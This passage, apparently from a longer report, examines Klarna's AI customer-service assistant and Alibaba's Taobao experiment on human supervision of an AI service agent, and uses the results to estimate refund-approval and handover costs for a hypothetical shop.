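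Siemiatkowski told Big Technology that headlines about a reversal were wrong. The assistant was handling about 1.3 million errands a month, work that had previously taken about 800 people. At 160 hours per person per month, that is about six minutes per errand, the same as the shop's assumption. Klarna had also given the assistant more tasks, such as telling customers why the company had turned them down for certain services.

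Siemiatkowski said on an earnings call that by November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million (CX Dive, 2025). Klarna said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and poor handling of complicated questions. Leggett also wondered how far the claimed savings reflected a wish to look good before Klarna's stock market listing.

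Klarna's customer service and operations costs rose over the same period. They were $53 million in the third quarter of 2025, up from $44 million a year earlier (Klarna, 2025), and $58 million in the second quarter of 2026, up from $51 million (Klarna, 2026).

Whether that looks like a saving depends on the measure. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the bill fell from about 6.2% to 5.6% of revenue but rose from about 46 to 48 cents per active customer. The assistant may well have prevented a larger increase, but the accounts don't show what Klarna would have spent without it.

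Accounts also differ on whether Klarna laid off workers. CX Dive reported that it did, and that it paused hiring, when it introduced the assistant. CX Foundation (2026) reports that Siemiatkowski later said nobody at Klarna lost their job, because the company cut outsourcing and didn't replace people who left. Klarna (2026) says its headcount has fallen 49% since 2022, though that figure covers the whole company.

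Klarna's own figures show its AI assistant's work growing from the equivalent of 700 agents to 853, so Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* goes too far in describing the company as scaling down the system. Klarna told Forbes that it wasn't abandoning AI, according to CX Today. In November 2026, Klarna gave a small group of users a new assistant for shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*.

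Klarna kept its AI but hired people again because of concerns about service quality and customers' access to a person. Its experience isn't evidence about whether people should approve refunds. A shop could let its agent pay every refund without review and still offer a person to any customer who asks for one.

### The Taobao experiment

Alibaba's test on its Taobao marketplace provides stronger evidence about service work because it had a randomly chosen comparison group. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* covers 647 service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. For two weeks, people handled every chat. Then 302 of the workers began supervising an AI agent that handled standard problems. They could take over its chats, and they handled all other chats themselves. The other 345 workers had no agent.

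The workers supervised conversations and didn't approve payments, and the 2024 system is much older than today's agents. The experiment is therefore more useful for estimating the cost of handovers than for judging the value of human approval.

Chats on standard problems were 16.8% shorter for the workers with the agent, and customers rated those chats 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale, though only 17% of all chats received a rating. Repeat contacts didn't clearly change in the main analysis, but they rose when the researchers compared workers hour by hour instead of day by day.

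The researchers then looked at 11,069 chats that the agent had started and matched each with a similar chat that a person had handled from the beginning.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.858 |
| Software called a worker for a technical problem | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
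| Software called a worker for an unhappy customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points, weak evidence | −0.524 |

The study reports changes in the logarithm of duration as percentages, which distorts the larger ones. Correctly converted, the figures show that chats the agent finished alone were about 48% shorter, and those with unhappy customers were about 50% longer. The increase for technical problems was about 21%.

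Workers seemed to make less effort when the software called them in to help an unhappy customer. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 when the problem was technical, and showed less initiative in asking questions and offering solutions, though their empathy scores were similar. The researchers suggest that workers gave up on customers they thought they couldn't win back. These handovers tended to come late in the chat, when the customer was already angry.

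The figures for unhappy customers probably exaggerate the harm from handovers. The researchers could match chats by type of problem and customer history, but not all the comparison chats involved a customer who had become angry. Some of the angry customers might have given a low rating whoever served them. The 0.412-point fall doesn't have this weakness, because it comes from comparing all the standard chats of randomly assigned workers.

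Workers who stepped in without a prompt had better results, perhaps because they acted earlier, but they also chose which chats to join. A shop could similarly have a person take over when a customer first objects to a refused refund, instead of letting the agent argue.

### What handovers do to the saving

The shop saves $6,000 only if the agent finishes all 2,000 conversations. If staff had to take over 200 of them, and each took as much staff time as it would have without the agent, the saving would fall to $5,400. If staff took over 65% of conversations, as they did with the agent's chats on Taobao, the saving would be $2,100. Reviewing refunds above $50 would then reduce it to $290.

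Today's agents should need fewer handovers. A handover may save some labour even when the customer's chat takes longer. In the technical cases on Taobao, workers accounted for 65% of the exchanges with the customer, so the agent had already done part of the work.

In 43% of all chats on Taobao, the customer contacted the platform again about the same problem within seven days. The shop's assumption that a quarter of waiting customers ask about their refund may therefore be too low. If 43% asked, and each question took a support worker two minutes, repeat contacts would cost 43 cents per request instead of 25.

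The experiment also found that workers who supervised the agent finished their other chats 1.8% faster, and customers rated those chats 0.091 points higher. The workers switched away from those chats slightly less often, which suggests that the agent had freed some of their attention. These chats made up 94% of the total, so the small improvement may have mattered to Alibaba. Across all chats, the average length fell by 3.2%, and ratings didn't clearly change.

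Pay may have contributed to this pattern. Alibaba paid workers a quality bonus on the chats they handled themselves but paid them for standard problems by volume alone, which gave them a reason to put their effort into their own chats. A shop that pays support staff for good ratings and asks them to approve refunds between chats could expect them to neglect the approvals.

Alibaba paid by volume for standard problems whether the agent or a worker solved them, so shorter chats didn't automatically reduce its wage bill. The coffee machine shop's $6,000 is also only an estimate of time saved. The shop saves money if it employs fewer people, buys less outsourced support or gives its staff other useful work. Employers have to pay the approvers either way. Alibaba evidently thought its agent was worthwhile, since it extended the system to all its service workers the day after the experiment ended.
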